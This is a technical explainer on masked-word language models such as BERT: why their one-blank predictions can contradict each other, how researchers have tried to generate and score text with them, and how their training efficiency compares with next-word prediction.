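In the top row, the fall from 74.7 to 21.6 means that the typical probability of the correct adjacent pair rose about twelvefold, from 1 in 5,577 to 1 in 466. The gain is much smaller for words at random positions, which usually depend less on each other. All the joint distributions came from BERT's own predictions, so BERT had learned a good deal about which words go together, even though its predictions for two blanks cannot express it.

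BERT-large predicted single missing words better than the smaller BERT-base, but it did worse on adjacent pairs when it filled the two blanks independently.

### More predictions than one distribution needs

Filling one blank at a time takes account of the link between the words, but the resulting probability can depend on the order. BERT can predict "New" with both words missing and then "York" with "New" in place, or it can predict "York" first and then "New". In each case, the probability of the pair is the product of the two predictions. For the true distribution, both products are 0.5, but the design of a masked-word model does not ensure that BERT's two products are equal.

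Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, trace the problem to a surplus of predictions. Take texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. There are V^L possible texts, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so a joint distribution has

V^L − 1

probabilities that can vary freely. The last one is whatever remains.

A next-word model supplies exactly this many. It has V − 1 free probabilities for the first token, V − 1 for the second after each of the V possible first tokens, and so on:

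(V − 1)(1 + V + V² + … + V^(L−1)) = V^L − 1

Now let a masked-word model predict one missing token from all the others. The blank can be in L places, the remaining tokens can take V^(L−1) forms, and each prediction has V − 1 free probabilities. The total is

L × V^(L−1) × (V − 1) = L(V^L − V^(L−1))

For two-word texts with a vocabulary of two words, a joint distribution has 2² − 1 = 3 free probabilities. A next-word model also has 3: one for the first word, and one for the second word after each possible first word. Counting only predictions for texts with one blank, a masked-word model has 2 × (4 − 2) = 4, because it predicts each word from each possible value of the other. For texts of 20 tokens and BERT's vocabulary of 30,000, the same count gives about 20 times as many free probabilities as a joint distribution has.

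The surplus makes contradictions possible but not certain. If a surveyor measures all three angles of a triangle, they may not add up to 180 degrees. If the surveyor measures two and calculates the third, the total is always 180, even if both measurements are poor. Similarly, as Young and colleagues point out, a next-word model's predictions are consistent however it was trained, and even if it is untrained.

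### A contradiction in two words

Consider a language with only the words "tick" and "tock", in which every text has two words. A masked-word model makes these four predictions:

| Visible word | Missing word | Probability of "tick" | Probability of "tock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tick" in first place | second | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "tock" in first place | second | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "tick" in second place | first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
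| "tock" in second place | first | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 1, and all four make it likely that the two words differ. Yet no joint distribution fits the whole table. One can check this with the odds ratio, which measures how strongly the two words depend on each other:

R = P(tick tick) × P(tock tock) / [P(tick tock) × P(tock tick)]

The first row gives the ratio of "tick tick" to "tick tock", which is 0.1/0.9. How often texts start with "tick" doesn't matter, because that number appears in both probabilities and cancels. The second row gives the ratio of "tock tick" to "tock tock", which is 0.9/0.1. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives R = 1/81. The third and fourth rows give R from the other direction, as 0.2/0.8 divided by 0.8/0.2, or 1/16. A joint distribution has only one odds ratio, so these four predictions cannot all come from the same distribution. The requirement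 that the two results match also explains the surplus in the count, because it is one equation and reduces the four free probabilities to three.

Because of this contradiction, the probability of a whole text can depend on the order in which its blanks are filled. Suppose the model gives "tick" and "tock" a probability of 0.5 each in either blank when both words are missing. If a program fills the first blank first, "tick tock" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it fills the second blank first, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Changing the starting probabilities would not remove the conflict, because the odds ratio would still be 1/81 in one order and 1/16 in the other.

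Each order gives a proper joint distribution, with four probabilities that add up to 1, but the two orders give two distributions instead of one. A six-word sentence has 720 orders, and each may give the sentence a different probability.

### Multiplying the one-blank predictions

Hiding each word in turn and multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the hidden words avoids choosing an order, but the product is not a probability. Statisticians call it the pseudo-likelihood, and McAllester's lecture slides *Masked Language Modeling (MLM) Gibbs Sampling and Pseudo-Likelihood* (2022) connect it to masked-word training. In the example with two cities, "New" is certain given "York", and "York" is certain given "New", so the product for "New York" is 1. The product for "Los Angeles" is also 1, so the total is 2, but probabilities would have to add up to 1.

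Dividing every product by the total would make them add up to 1, but it can distort even perfect predictions. Torroba Hennigen and Kim give an example using two-word texts made from the words *a* and *b*. The text "a a" has a probability of 0.97, and the other three texts have 0.01 each. If the second word is *b*, the first is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. In the distribution built from the products, however, the probability that the first word is *a* drops from 50% to 2%. This happens because *b* rarely follows *a*, which makes the product for "a b" small even though the second word is already known to be *b*.

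The method also did badly on real text. For adjacent words in SNLI, it gave BERT-base a perplexity of 126, worse than the 74.7 from treating the blanks as independent.

Alex Wang and Kyunghyun Cho described BERT in 2019 as a Markov random field, a type of model that builds a joint distribution from scores in this way. Cho later withdrew the description in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak, but it is not an MRF*. He wrote that BERT gives a distribution for each token given all the others, but that there may be no joint distribution from which these can be derived.

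### Contradictions in trained models

Young and colleagues looked for such contradictions in RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training. They took pairs of adjacent words from web text and used another model to suggest alternatives. For "Brown cats are the most common type of pets in America", the alternatives to "Brown cats" were "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". Each set of four pairs involves eight one-blank probabilities, which the odds-ratio test relates to one another. They calculated each probability from the other seven and compared it with the one RoBERTa gave.

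Over 7,431 sets of pairs, the average difference in the logarithm was 0.836 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.792 for the larger one. A difference of 0.8 means that one probability is about 2.2 times the other. Some calculated values were greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. Young and colleagues admit that they collected the pairs in a "somewhat unprincipled" way and that other choices could change the figures, but the average difference would be zero for a consistent model however the pairs were collected.

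Torroba Hennigen and Kim give an example of how a masked-word model's predictions can conflict. They masked both "man" and "is" in "The man is at the casino". With "man" filled in, BERT gave "is" a probability of about 0.02 and "was" about 0.33. With "is" filled in, it gave "man" a probability of about 0.00002, and with "was" filled in, about 0.03. These four numbers can come from one distribution only if "is" is about 90 times as likely as "was" in the second blank overall, even though "was" is about 16 times as likely as "is" after "man". That is possible but implausible for English.

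A comparison of two methods for building a joint distribution from BERT's one-blank predictions also suggests that those predictions conflict. One method is guaranteed to recover the right joint distribution if the predictions are consistent, while the other only looks for the closest fit. For BERT-base on adjacent words in the SNLI dataset, the first method gave a perplexity of 589 and the second gave 21.6. If the predictions had been consistent, both methods would have produced the same distribution.

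In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) tested whether the order of filling in hidden words changes their probability. They hid two adjacent words and computed the probability of the original pair twice, filling in the left word first and then the right word first. Their texts came from Wikipedia and from about 2,000 news articles published after the models' training data ended. The two orders gave significantly different probabilities for all 18 models on Wikipedia and for 16 of the 18 on the news articles.

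For the seven masked-word models, the typical difference was close to zero, so neither order was much better overall. With tens of thousands of word pairs, even a tiny average difference would be statistically significant. The wide spread around zero is more informative, because it means the order often mattered a good deal for a particular pair. The spread was smaller in the larger models, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

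The other 11 models, versions of Llama 2 and Flan-T5, write their answers one token after another, and on average they were less consistent. Wagner and colleagues instructed these models to fill in a blank, so the result measures how consistently they do that task. A next-word model such as Llama 2 still has only one way to calculate the probability of a text from left to right.

Contradictions can also change a model's answers. Young and colleagues tested UL2-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to fill in missing passages of varying length, on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. They hid the answer along with different parts of the input. Because UL2 has an encoder and a decoder, they could supply the hidden input words to the decoder as text already written, so the model had the same information in each arrangement. On average, two arrangements led to different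 answers on 14% of the questions.

Accuracy improved when Young and colleagues chose the answer with the highest probability across several arrangements, so the arrangements evidently made partly different mistakes. The 14% may not apply to all of MMLU, because the researchers left out subjects on which the model did poorly.

### Would a perfect model be consistent?

These contradictions would not occur in a masked-word model that had learned perfectly. McAllester shows that a sufficiently flexible model with the lowest possible one-blank loss would reproduce the true conditional distributions of the text, and Torroba Hennigen and Kim extend the point to any number of blanks. True conditional distributions can't contradict each other because they all come from the same joint distribution. *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy* (2021) notes that a perfect model that predicts in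 any order would likewise give a text the same probability in every order, but that existing methods do not guarantee this.

The reply is correct, so the counting argument alone is not enough to reject masked-word prediction. But the reply does not solve the problem of independence. Kawamura and colleagues emphasise that multiplying separate predictions gives the wrong joint distribution even when each prediction is exact.

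Even perfect one-blank predictions may also not determine how likely a whole text is. McAllester shows that they determine a single distribution if any text can be changed into any other, one word at a time, without passing through a text of zero probability. The two cities fail this condition because any route from "New York" to "Los Angeles" passes through "New Angeles" or "Los York", which have zero probability. The one-blank predictions are therefore the same whether the traveller goes to New York half the time or nine times out of ten. A real model never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so there is always a route, but it may depend on tiny probabilities that the model has learned badly. McAllester adds that even when the distribution is unique, the predictions provide no direct way to calculate it or draw a text from it.

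Trained models are inconsistent partly because no term in the loss measures consistency. Training never compares the prediction of "York" given "New" with the prediction of "New" given "York". The network uses the same parameters for both predictions but computes them from different inputs, so small errors in one need not match those in the other. There are also far more possible texts with blanks than any training set can contain, so the model has to generalise for nearly all of them. Errors are therefore unavoidable, but Young and colleagues do not explain how the particular contradictions form during training.

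A next-word model also has errors, which can be just as large. They make its joint distribution inaccurate, but the model still defines only one. As Wagner and colleagues note, a consistent model is not necessarily a good one. A model that gave every word in the vocabulary the same probability everywhere would be consistent but useless for writing.

### Restoring a single probability

One remedy is to make the predictions more consistent with each other. Torroba Hennigen and Kim did this by replacing BERT's predictions with those of the closest joint distributions, which are consistent by construction. On SNLI, the new predictions for single missing words were slightly better than BERT's own. For adjacent words, BERT-base's perplexity on one blank fell from 13.8 to 13.3, but on XSUM it rose from 4.9 to 5.3. The calculation is practical only for pairs of words, because the number of combinations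 grows too quickly as words are added.

Another remedy is to train the model to make fewer predictions. In *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2022) point out that models trained to predict in any order define the same distribution in redundant ways. They trained their models on a smaller set of conditional distributions that could still fill in any combination of blanks, and the models gave higher probabilities to text and images as a result.

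Another option is to leave the trained model unchanged and fix the rule for choosing the next blank to fill. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, describe a masked diffusion model as a family of distributions, one for each way of choosing the next blank. Under a fixed rule, such as always taking the leftmost blank or the one with the most confident prediction, each text can be produced in only one order. To find the probability of a finished text, a program starts with every word blank and applies the rule at each step, recording the probability the model gives to the word that appears there in the text and then filling in that word. The product of these probabilities is the exact probability of the text under that rule.

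Different rules for computing a sentence's probability still give different results. Turok and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice tests, counting the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Its average score was 58.5% when it filled the blanks from left to right and 56.8% when it started with the most confident predictions. It was 54.3% with the usual method, which averages over random orders and gives only a lower bound on the probability. The gap was widest on reading questions from a law school admission test, where the scores were 65.1%, 60.2% and 55.4%, in the same order.

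A masked-word model can therefore give a sentence one exact probability once someone adds a rule for the order in which it fills the blanks. If the rule is to fill one blank at a time from left to right, the calculation applies the chain rule in the same order as a next-word model. If the program instead picks blanks at random or replaces words it has already written, it can produce the same text in many ways. The text's probability is then a sum over all of them, which usually takes too long to compute.

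## Attempts to write sentences with BERT

Since BERT can fill in a blank, researchers tried to make it write by giving it only blanks, or a beginning followed by blanks. Without further training, it writes poorly when given only blanks, and the sounder methods of generating text with it are slow. Masked-word models do better when a prompt or a sentence to translate narrows the choice of words, and they are good at ranking sentences that another program has written.

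### One blank at the end

The simplest method imitates a next-word model. A program adds a blank to the end of the text, BERT fills it, and the program adds another. *Can you use BERT to generate text?*, a blog post from January 2019, tests this on "although he had already eaten a large meal, he was still very hungry". When "hungry" was hidden but the full stop after it was kept, BERT's first choice was "hungry". Without the full stop, its first choice was "much", and its next prediction was a comma.

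BERT learned from complete passages, and every training input ended with a special end marker. The blog's code left out both the marker and the full stop, so nothing indicated that the sentence was about to end, and "still very much" was a reasonable continuation. Adding the marker makes the blank the last token of the text, where a full stop is a likely guess, so the sentence tends to end too soon.

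*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) describes a partial remedy for DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter successor to BERT. The program puts three blanks before the end marker, keeps only the prediction for the first, then adds a new blank. The two spare blanks leave room for the sentence to continue. Samuel tested this on German-to-English translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. DeBERTa scored 22.4 with two blanks, 23.7 with three and 23.9 with four. It was trained on gaps of up to three tokens, so another model might need a different number of blanks.

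A program can also lay out all the blanks at the start, but this fixes the sentence's length in advance. Twelve blanks produce twelve tokens, even if fewer would do.

BERT also has little context to use when most of the text is missing. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, hid tokens in 256 Wikipedia passages and had BERT restore them in up to 16 rounds, keeping its most confident predictions each time. It restored 61.0% of the tokens correctly when 15% were missing, 24.4% when 60% were missing, and 1.9% when all were missing. The last figure is unsurprising because BERT had no way to tell which passage had been hidden. Repetition is a clearer sign of failure. When all the tokens were missing, 62% of the four-token sequences in the output were repeats, compared with 1% when 15% were missing. Always taking the most probable word probably made this worse.

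### Redrawing one word at a time

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, used a method from statistics called Gibbs sampling, which lets BERT revise its own text:

1. Start with a row of blanks as long as the desired text.
2. Pick a position at random and blank it out.
3. Compute BERT's probabilities for that position, given everything in the other positions.
4. Draw a word from those probabilities and put it in.
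5. Go back to step 2, and repeat many times.

The program draws each word based on the words already in place, and it can return to any position to replace an early mistake. Wang and Cho drew only from the 100 most probable words, which gave the most coherent text.

They produced 1,000 sequences of 40 tokens with each of two versions of BERT, and the same number with GPT, which wrote from left to right. They measured the perplexity of these texts under a separate next-word model trained on Wikipedia. Three people also rated the fluency of 100 texts from each model. The last column of the table shows how much the texts from one source overlap, so a lower number means more variety.

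| Source of the text | Perplexity | Fluency (out of 4) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 154 | 2.80 | 40.0 |
| BERT-base | 279 | 2.65 | 10.1 |
| BERT-large | 331 | 2.37 | 9.4 |
| Real sentences from Wikipedia | 54 | not rated | 9.8 |
| Real sentences from books | 314 | not rated | 12.5 |

The perplexities are weak evidence about quality. Real sentences from books scored worse than BERT-base's output, and Wang and Cho admit that the measure partly reflects how much a text's subject matter differs from Wikipedia's. Yet GPT, which had trained only on books, produced text that scored much better than real book sentences. Wang and Cho suspect that GPT wrote simple, generic sentences, which are easy to predict, and the high overlap supports this. In a more extreme case, Amador Díaz López's experiment, the average loss of a version of GPT-2 on BERT's output fell from 3.75 to 1.51 as the share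 of missing tokens rose from 15% to 100%, so the most repetitive text had the best score.

The human ratings are a fairer test. Judging by their spread, the gap between GPT and BERT-base could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT and BERT-large is too wide for that. Fluent text can still make little sense. One of BERT-base's samples begins "the nearest regional centre is alemanno, with another connection to potenza and maradona", which is grammatical but lists Maradona, a footballer, as a place.

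### Cho's correction and a repair

Wang and Cho justified their method by describing BERT as a Markov random field in which a sentence's total score is the sum of BERT's scores for each word given all the others. Cho later withdrew this description, explaining that he had mistakenly assumed that a word affects only the score at its own position. Each word is also part of the input from which BERT computes the scores at the other positions, so changing "York" to "Orleans" changes the score of "New" too.

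BERT's prediction for one blank does not account for these side effects, so sampling a word from it is not a correct Gibbs step for that total score. A correct step would have to rescore the sentence with every vocabulary word in the blank. For a sentence of 40 tokens, redrawing a single word would take over a million runs of the network.

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, found a cheaper way to sample sentences according to their total scores. They used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, in which BERT only proposes a new word. The program then accepts the proposal with probability

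a = min(1, [s(new) / s(old)] × [q(old) / q(new)])

Here s is *e* raised to the sentence's total score, and q is BERT's probability for the word in the blank. Suppose the new sentence has twice the s of the old one, and BERT gives the new word a probability of 0.4 and the old word 0.1. Then a = 2 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.5, and the program makes the change half the time. The second ratio corrects for BERT proposing some words more often than others. In the long run, each sentence appears in proportion to its s. The program never has to add up s over all possible sentences, because that sum cancels in the first ratio.

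Goyal and colleagues tried two versions of the total score, one adding up BERT's raw scores and the other adding up the logarithms of its probabilities after softmax. Raw scores worked better for free writing. Three people rated the sentences on a four-point scale. For BERT-large, average fluency rose from 1.15 with plain Gibbs sampling to 2.25, and average coherence rose from 1.15 to 2.0. Plain sampling did much worse here than in Wang and Cho's test, probably because Goyal and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary rather than only the 100 most probable words.

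The repair requires the program to score sentences by hiding each token in turn, so a step on a 40-token sentence takes roughly 40 times as much computation as a plain Gibbs step. In free writing, only about one in ten of these steps changed the sentence, compared with more than half for plain Gibbs sampling.

### What the simple chain converges to

Plain sampling has a sound basis of its own. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, cite a theorem about programs that choose at random which position to redraw. After enough steps, such a program produces sentences from a single joint distribution, even if BERT's predictions are inconsistent with each other. If BERT's predictions approach the true ones with more training data, this distribution approaches the true distribution of sentences. A program that goes through the positions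 in a fixed order also settles on a distribution, but which one can depend on the order.

In the language of "tick" and "tock", the contradictory predictions gave "tick tock" a probability of 0.45 when the words were drawn in one order and 0.40 in the other. When the position to redraw is chosen at random, half the steps redraw the second word, which then matches the first with probability 0.1, and the other half redraw the first word, which then matches the second with probability 0.2. In the long run the two words therefore match 15% of the time, and "tick tock" and "tock tick" each have a probability of 0.425, a compromise between the contradictory predictions.

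Reaching this distribution can take a very long time. Once a sentence contains "Papua New Guinea", each of the three words is almost certain given the other two, so the program rarely changes any of them. Sometimes the whole sentence stayed the same for 5,000 sweeps, where a sweep is as many steps as the sentence has tokens. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore gave the program a 1 in 1,000 chance per sweep of starting again from blanks. They discarded the first 1,000 sweeps and then kept one sentence in every 500. Each 11-token sentence they kept therefore took 5,500 runs of BERT, while a next-word model needs one run per token.

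Shorter runs of Gibbs sampling can fail badly. When Samuel used it to translate from German to English with DeBERTa, 500 steps gave a BLEU score of at most 2.6, compared with 23.7 for writing from left to right with three blanks. The output often repeated a token over and over or strung together unrelated phrases.

With long runs, BERT's sentences were fairly natural. Yamakoshi and colleagues asked about 1,000 people to rate sentences from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). Short sentences from BERT scored about 10 points below real ones from Wikipedia and 25 points above those from an LSTM, an older type of next-word network. The study did not compare BERT with GPT. BERT's ratings fell by 14 points for longer sentences, while Wikipedia's did not change. One of the low-rated sentences was "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters".

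Metropolis–Hastings sampling scored 15 points below the plain method on short sentences, the reverse of what Goyal and colleagues had found. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that Goyal's result depended on translation, where the source text keeps the output sensible, or on much shorter runs. Translation cannot be the whole explanation, because Goyal and colleagues' raters also preferred Metropolis–Hastings for free writing. The length of the runs may matter more, because many of the sentences with the highest total scores were full of repeated phrases or names like "Papua New Guinea", and a program that samples by score will find more of them the longer it runs. Yamakoshi and colleagues also scored sentences by the sum of log-probabilities, the version of the score that had done worse in free writing.

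### Ranking sentences that already exist

The same sum of log-probabilities is useful for comparing finished sentences. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, call it the pseudo-log-likelihood:

PLL = log P(x₁ | all other tokens) + … + log P(x_T | all other tokens)

This is the logarithm of the pseudo-likelihood, not the log-probability of the sentence. Salazar and colleagues illustrate the difference with "San Francisco". GPT-2 gave "San" a log-probability of −7.7, and "Francisco" after it −0.9. The total of about −8.7 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 6,000. RoBERTa gave "San" −0.006 with "Francisco" visible, and "Francisco" −1.0 with "San" visible. The total of about −1.0 reflects how well the two words fit together and is not lowered by the name's rarity.

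A language model's score for a sentence helps a speech recogniser choose between possible transcriptions. Salazar and colleagues took 100 candidates for each recording and combined the recogniser's own score with the language model's. The share of wrong words fell from 7.3% to 5.6% with GPT-2, 5.4% with BERT and 5.3% with RoBERTa, using the smaller version of each.

They also used 67,000 pairs of sentences, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. GPT-2 gave the acceptable sentence the higher score in 82.6% of pairs, and the larger RoBERTa in 86.5%. People agreed with the expected answer 88.6% of the time. In one pair, "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill" was followed by either "have" or "has". GPT-2 gave the sentence with "has" the higher score, possibly because of the singular name just before the verb. BERT gave the sentence with "have" the higher score, and its score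 for the verb could also draw on the words that follow.

The score can still mislead when tokens strongly predict each other. Samuel gives the example of "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which DeBERTa's vocabulary splits into nine tokens. Each is almost certain given the other eight, so the word scores higher (−2.1) than the far more common "super" (−9.6). Hiding the next two tokens along with the one being scored reduces the problem. On a test of choosing the right name to complete a news summary, this raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 80.9% to 87.1%. Scoring from left to right with the chain rule gave 77.2%, probably because DeBERTa was never trained to predict words that way.

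### Filling blanks in parallel to translate

Masked-word prediction worked much better in translation. In *Mask-Predict*, Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder-decoder to fill in blanks in a translation, given the whole source sentence. They hid anywhere from one word of the translation to all of them, so training included completely blank translations.

The model first predicts the length of the translation from the source text, and the program lays out that many blanks. The model fills all of them at once with its most probable words. The program then blanks out the words with the lowest probabilities, and the model fills them in again. This repeats with fewer blanks each round. In practice, the program tries several lengths in parallel and keeps the translation with the highest average log-probability.

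Ghazvininejad and colleagues give an example in which their model translates a German sentence about French troops into English. The first round gave "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November". The model had filled each position independently, and two neighbouring positions both got "completed". In the second round, the program kept "The", "20", "November" and the full stop, and the model predicted the other eight tokens again. In the third round it predicted four tokens again, which gave "The withdrawal of French combat troops was completed on November 20th".

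In English-to-German translation, repeated words made up 16.7% of the tokens after one round and 1.1% after four. The BLEU score rose from 18.1 after one round to 25.9 after four and 27.0 after ten. A left-to-right model of the same size scored 27.7. With fewer rounds, the masked-word model could translate three times as fast as the left-to-right model, but it scored about 2 BLEU points lower.

Much of this success comes from the source sentence, which already determines most of the content. The model mainly has to choose between a few wordings, and fixing a few words is often enough to settle the choice. As is common for models that write in parallel, Ghazvininejad and colleagues also trained theirs on translations written by a left-to-right model rather than by people. The method therefore still depended on next-word prediction.

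Metropolis–Hastings sampling also did well in translation. Goyal and colleagues applied it to the same kind of model and gradually shifted the sampling towards the highest-scoring translations. It scored 30.1 BLEU from German to English, compared with 29.3 for Mask-Predict and 30.2 for a left-to-right model.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 successor to GPT-2, made next-word models more attractive because it could do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. This ability is called in-context learning. Samuel showed that DeBERTa, released about a month after GPT-3, has this ability too. The table compares DeBERTa with a similarly sized version of GPT-3, with one worked example in each prompt.

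| Task | What the model does | DeBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Ranks given answers | 68.4 | 57.8 |
| Choosing story endings and resolving pronouns | Ranks given answers | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| Translation (BLEU) | Writes | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Writes | 14.3 | 26.5 |

DeBERTa generally did better on tasks where it could rank given answers and worse where it had to write, though the two models were about equal on multiple-choice science questions. Samuel attributes the weak translations partly to DeBERTa's English-only training text. He suspects that the training task itself led to the weak trivia answers, because a model can fill in a blank without storing the fact in its parameters if the passage mentions that fact elsewhere. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training task, because DeBERTa was trained with over three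 times as much computation but on much less text.

Liu, Xie and colleagues' theoretical study *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) also finds that in-context learning does not require next-word prediction. The study derives upper limits on the error for both training methods, and as training data grows, these limits shrink at the same rate. In its experiments, small models of both kinds learned mathematical functions from examples about equally well. Those tasks only require predicting one missing value, so the results are weak evidence of how well either kind of model writes.

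Further training makes even the original BERT more useful. Amador Díaz López gave BERT-base multiple-choice science questions and had it write the answer into blanks. It was right 11.0% of the time, and 71% of its outputs matched none of the options. After ordinary masked-word training on about 100,000 examples of such answers, only 9% of its outputs matched none of the options, but its accuracy was 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. RoBERTa-large reached 44.2% with the same training, so part of the problem was BERT's limited knowledge and not the way it wrote.

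In *dLLM*, Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026) made a chatbot from ModernBERT, a much newer model of the same type as BERT. They fine-tuned it on conversations, hiding varying shares of each answer, and did not change its architecture. The larger version solved 9.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 2.1% for GPT-2-medium and 11.3% for Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a next-word chatbot of similar size. On the MMLU exam questions, it scored 29.6%, compared with 22.9% for GPT-2-medium and 35.0% for the Qwen chatbot.

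## How much each objective learns from a passage, and what writing costs

Each time the network processes a passage, next-word prediction trains it on every token, while masked-word prediction trains it only on the few that were hidden. The extra predictions speed up learning early in training, but the eventual gain is much less than proportional to their number, and masked-word models still do better on many reading tasks. Next-word models have a clearer advantage in writing, because they can store and reuse their computation for earlier tokens.

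### Predictions per passage

GPT and BERT could process passages of up to 512 tokens. On a passage of that length, causal attention lets a next-word model make 512 predictions in one pass through the network. BERT's training hides 15% of the positions, so BERT makes about 77 predictions. Both passes take about the same amount of computation, because the network computes a vector for every position whether or not the loss includes it.

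BERT cannot also score the other 435 tokens, because they are visible and the model could copy them. Yang and colleagues point out that if the training program hid them too, there would be no context left to predict from. To score every token once with 15% hidden at a time, the program would have to run the passage through the network seven times.

Devlin and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens for 90% of BERT's training steps, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. Each passage gave about 19 predictions. BERT's batches were four times as large as GPT's, but only about 19,200 of the 128,000 tokens in each counted towards the loss, compared with all 32,000 in a GPT batch.

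### Why six times the predictions is not six times the learning

Devlin and colleagues compared how quickly models learn from the two objectives by stopping pretraining at various points and fine-tuning on MNLI, the test of logical relations between sentences. The masked-word model converged only slightly more slowly than the left-to-right one, and its accuracy was higher almost from the start. This suggests that next-word prediction does not teach a model more than six times as much from the same text. However, the comparison doesn't measure learning speed alone, because the left-to-right model also had to do the test without using the words to the right of each position, which may have hidden some of its advantage in training.

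Some predictions teach the model much more than others. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, each prediction pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. The push is 90 times as strong when p is 0.1 as when p is 0.99. Once the model has learned "Hong Kong", it therefore learns little from filling in a blank before "Kong". A strong push may not be useful either. The first word of a passage is hard to predict, but because nothing comes before it, the model can learn little from it except which words tend to come first.

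Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with XLNet, which predicts tokens in random order. They could have scored its predictions for every token, but it converged slowly in preliminary experiments. To make the task easier to learn, they scored only the last tokens in each order, about one in six, which had the most context.

The predictions from one passage also overlap, because they share a subject and a style, and neighbouring next-word predictions have almost the same context. Training averages over these predictions. Even if they were independent, the random error in the average would shrink only with the square root of their number, so 6.7 times as many predictions would make it about 2.6 times smaller.

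### Scoring every token without hiding more

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) scores every token while leaving most of the text intact. A small masked-word model fills the blanks with plausible words, and a larger model judges whether each token is the original. Given "The early bird catches the fish", the larger model should mark "fish" as a replacement and the other five words as original. The larger model cannot write, because it only makes yes-or-no judgements, but it can be compared with BERT on reading tasks.

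To find out where the improvement came from, Clark and colleagues also trained models on tasks partway between BERT's and ELECTRA's. The table gives the models' average scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

| Training task | Tokens scored | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the words behind the blanks (BERT) | 15% | 82.2 |
| Predict the original words behind plausible replacements | 15% | 82.4 |
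| Judge whether tokens are original | 15% | 82.4 |
| Predict the original word at every position | 100% | 84.3 |
| Judge whether tokens are original (ELECTRA) | 100% | 85.0 |

Scoring all the tokens added 1.9 points when the model predicted words and 2.6 when it judged whether each token had been replaced. Using plausible words instead of blanks added only 0.2. Learning from every position clearly helps, but most of the additional predictions here concern unchanged tokens, which are much easier to predict than the next word. The experiment therefore does not show how much a next-word model's additional predictions help.

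A small ELECTRA scored 76.0 on GLUE after about an eighth of the computation that a BERT of the same size needed to reach 75.1. Small ELECTRA models still scored higher when Clark and colleagues trained both kinds until they stopped improving, so faster learning explains only part of their advantage.

### Hiding more than 15%

A simpler way to get more predictions is to hide more tokens. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, trained models the size of BERT-large and found that hiding 40% of tokens worked better than hiding 15%. The SQuAD score rose from 88.0 to 89.8 and the MNLI score from 84.2 to 84.5. On two tests, the model trained with 40% hidden reached the 15% model's final accuracy in about half the training time. The best rate depended on model size: it was 20% for models with 124 million parameters and 15% for those with 51 million.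 With over four times as many training steps, hiding 40% and hiding 15% gave similar results.

Even a model trained with 80% of the tokens hidden kept about 95% of its performance after fine-tuning. Its perplexity on the hidden tokens was 1,141, compared with 17.7 at the usual masking rate. A model can therefore be very bad at its training task and still learn a good deal about language.

A higher masking rate gives the model more predictions to learn from but less context for each. Wettig and colleagues separated these two effects. In one test, they hid 40% of each passage but scored only half of the blanks, or 20% of the passage. In another, they hid 20% at a time but scored 40% in total by running each passage through the network twice with different blanks.

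| Tokens hidden | Tokens scored | Passes per passage | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 1 | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 84.5 | 91.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 85.7 | 92.0 |
| 10% | 40% | 4 | 86.3 | 92.3 |
| 5% | 40% | 8 | 86.9 | 92.2 |

More predictions helped, and so did more context. With 40% of tokens hidden, scoring twice as many tokens added 0.8 points on MNLI. With 40% scored, hiding 20% instead of 40% added 1.2 points but doubled the computation. The setting in the last row took eight times as much computation.

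Next-word prediction trains a model to predict every token in a passage, with half the passage hidden from each prediction on average. Each prediction gets its own context within a single pass, whereas a masked-word model would need repeated passes to do the same. Wettig and colleagues suggest that masked-word training could become much faster if a model could process a passage once and then predict many small sets of blanks, perhaps by changing the attention pattern.

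### A direct comparison at larger scale

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* compares the two objectives directly. The researchers trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, most of them on about 100 billion tokens of English web text, and fine-tuned them in over 15,000 runs. Unlike the BERT team in 2018, they gave the next-word models bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, so those models could also use the words to the right of each position in the tests.

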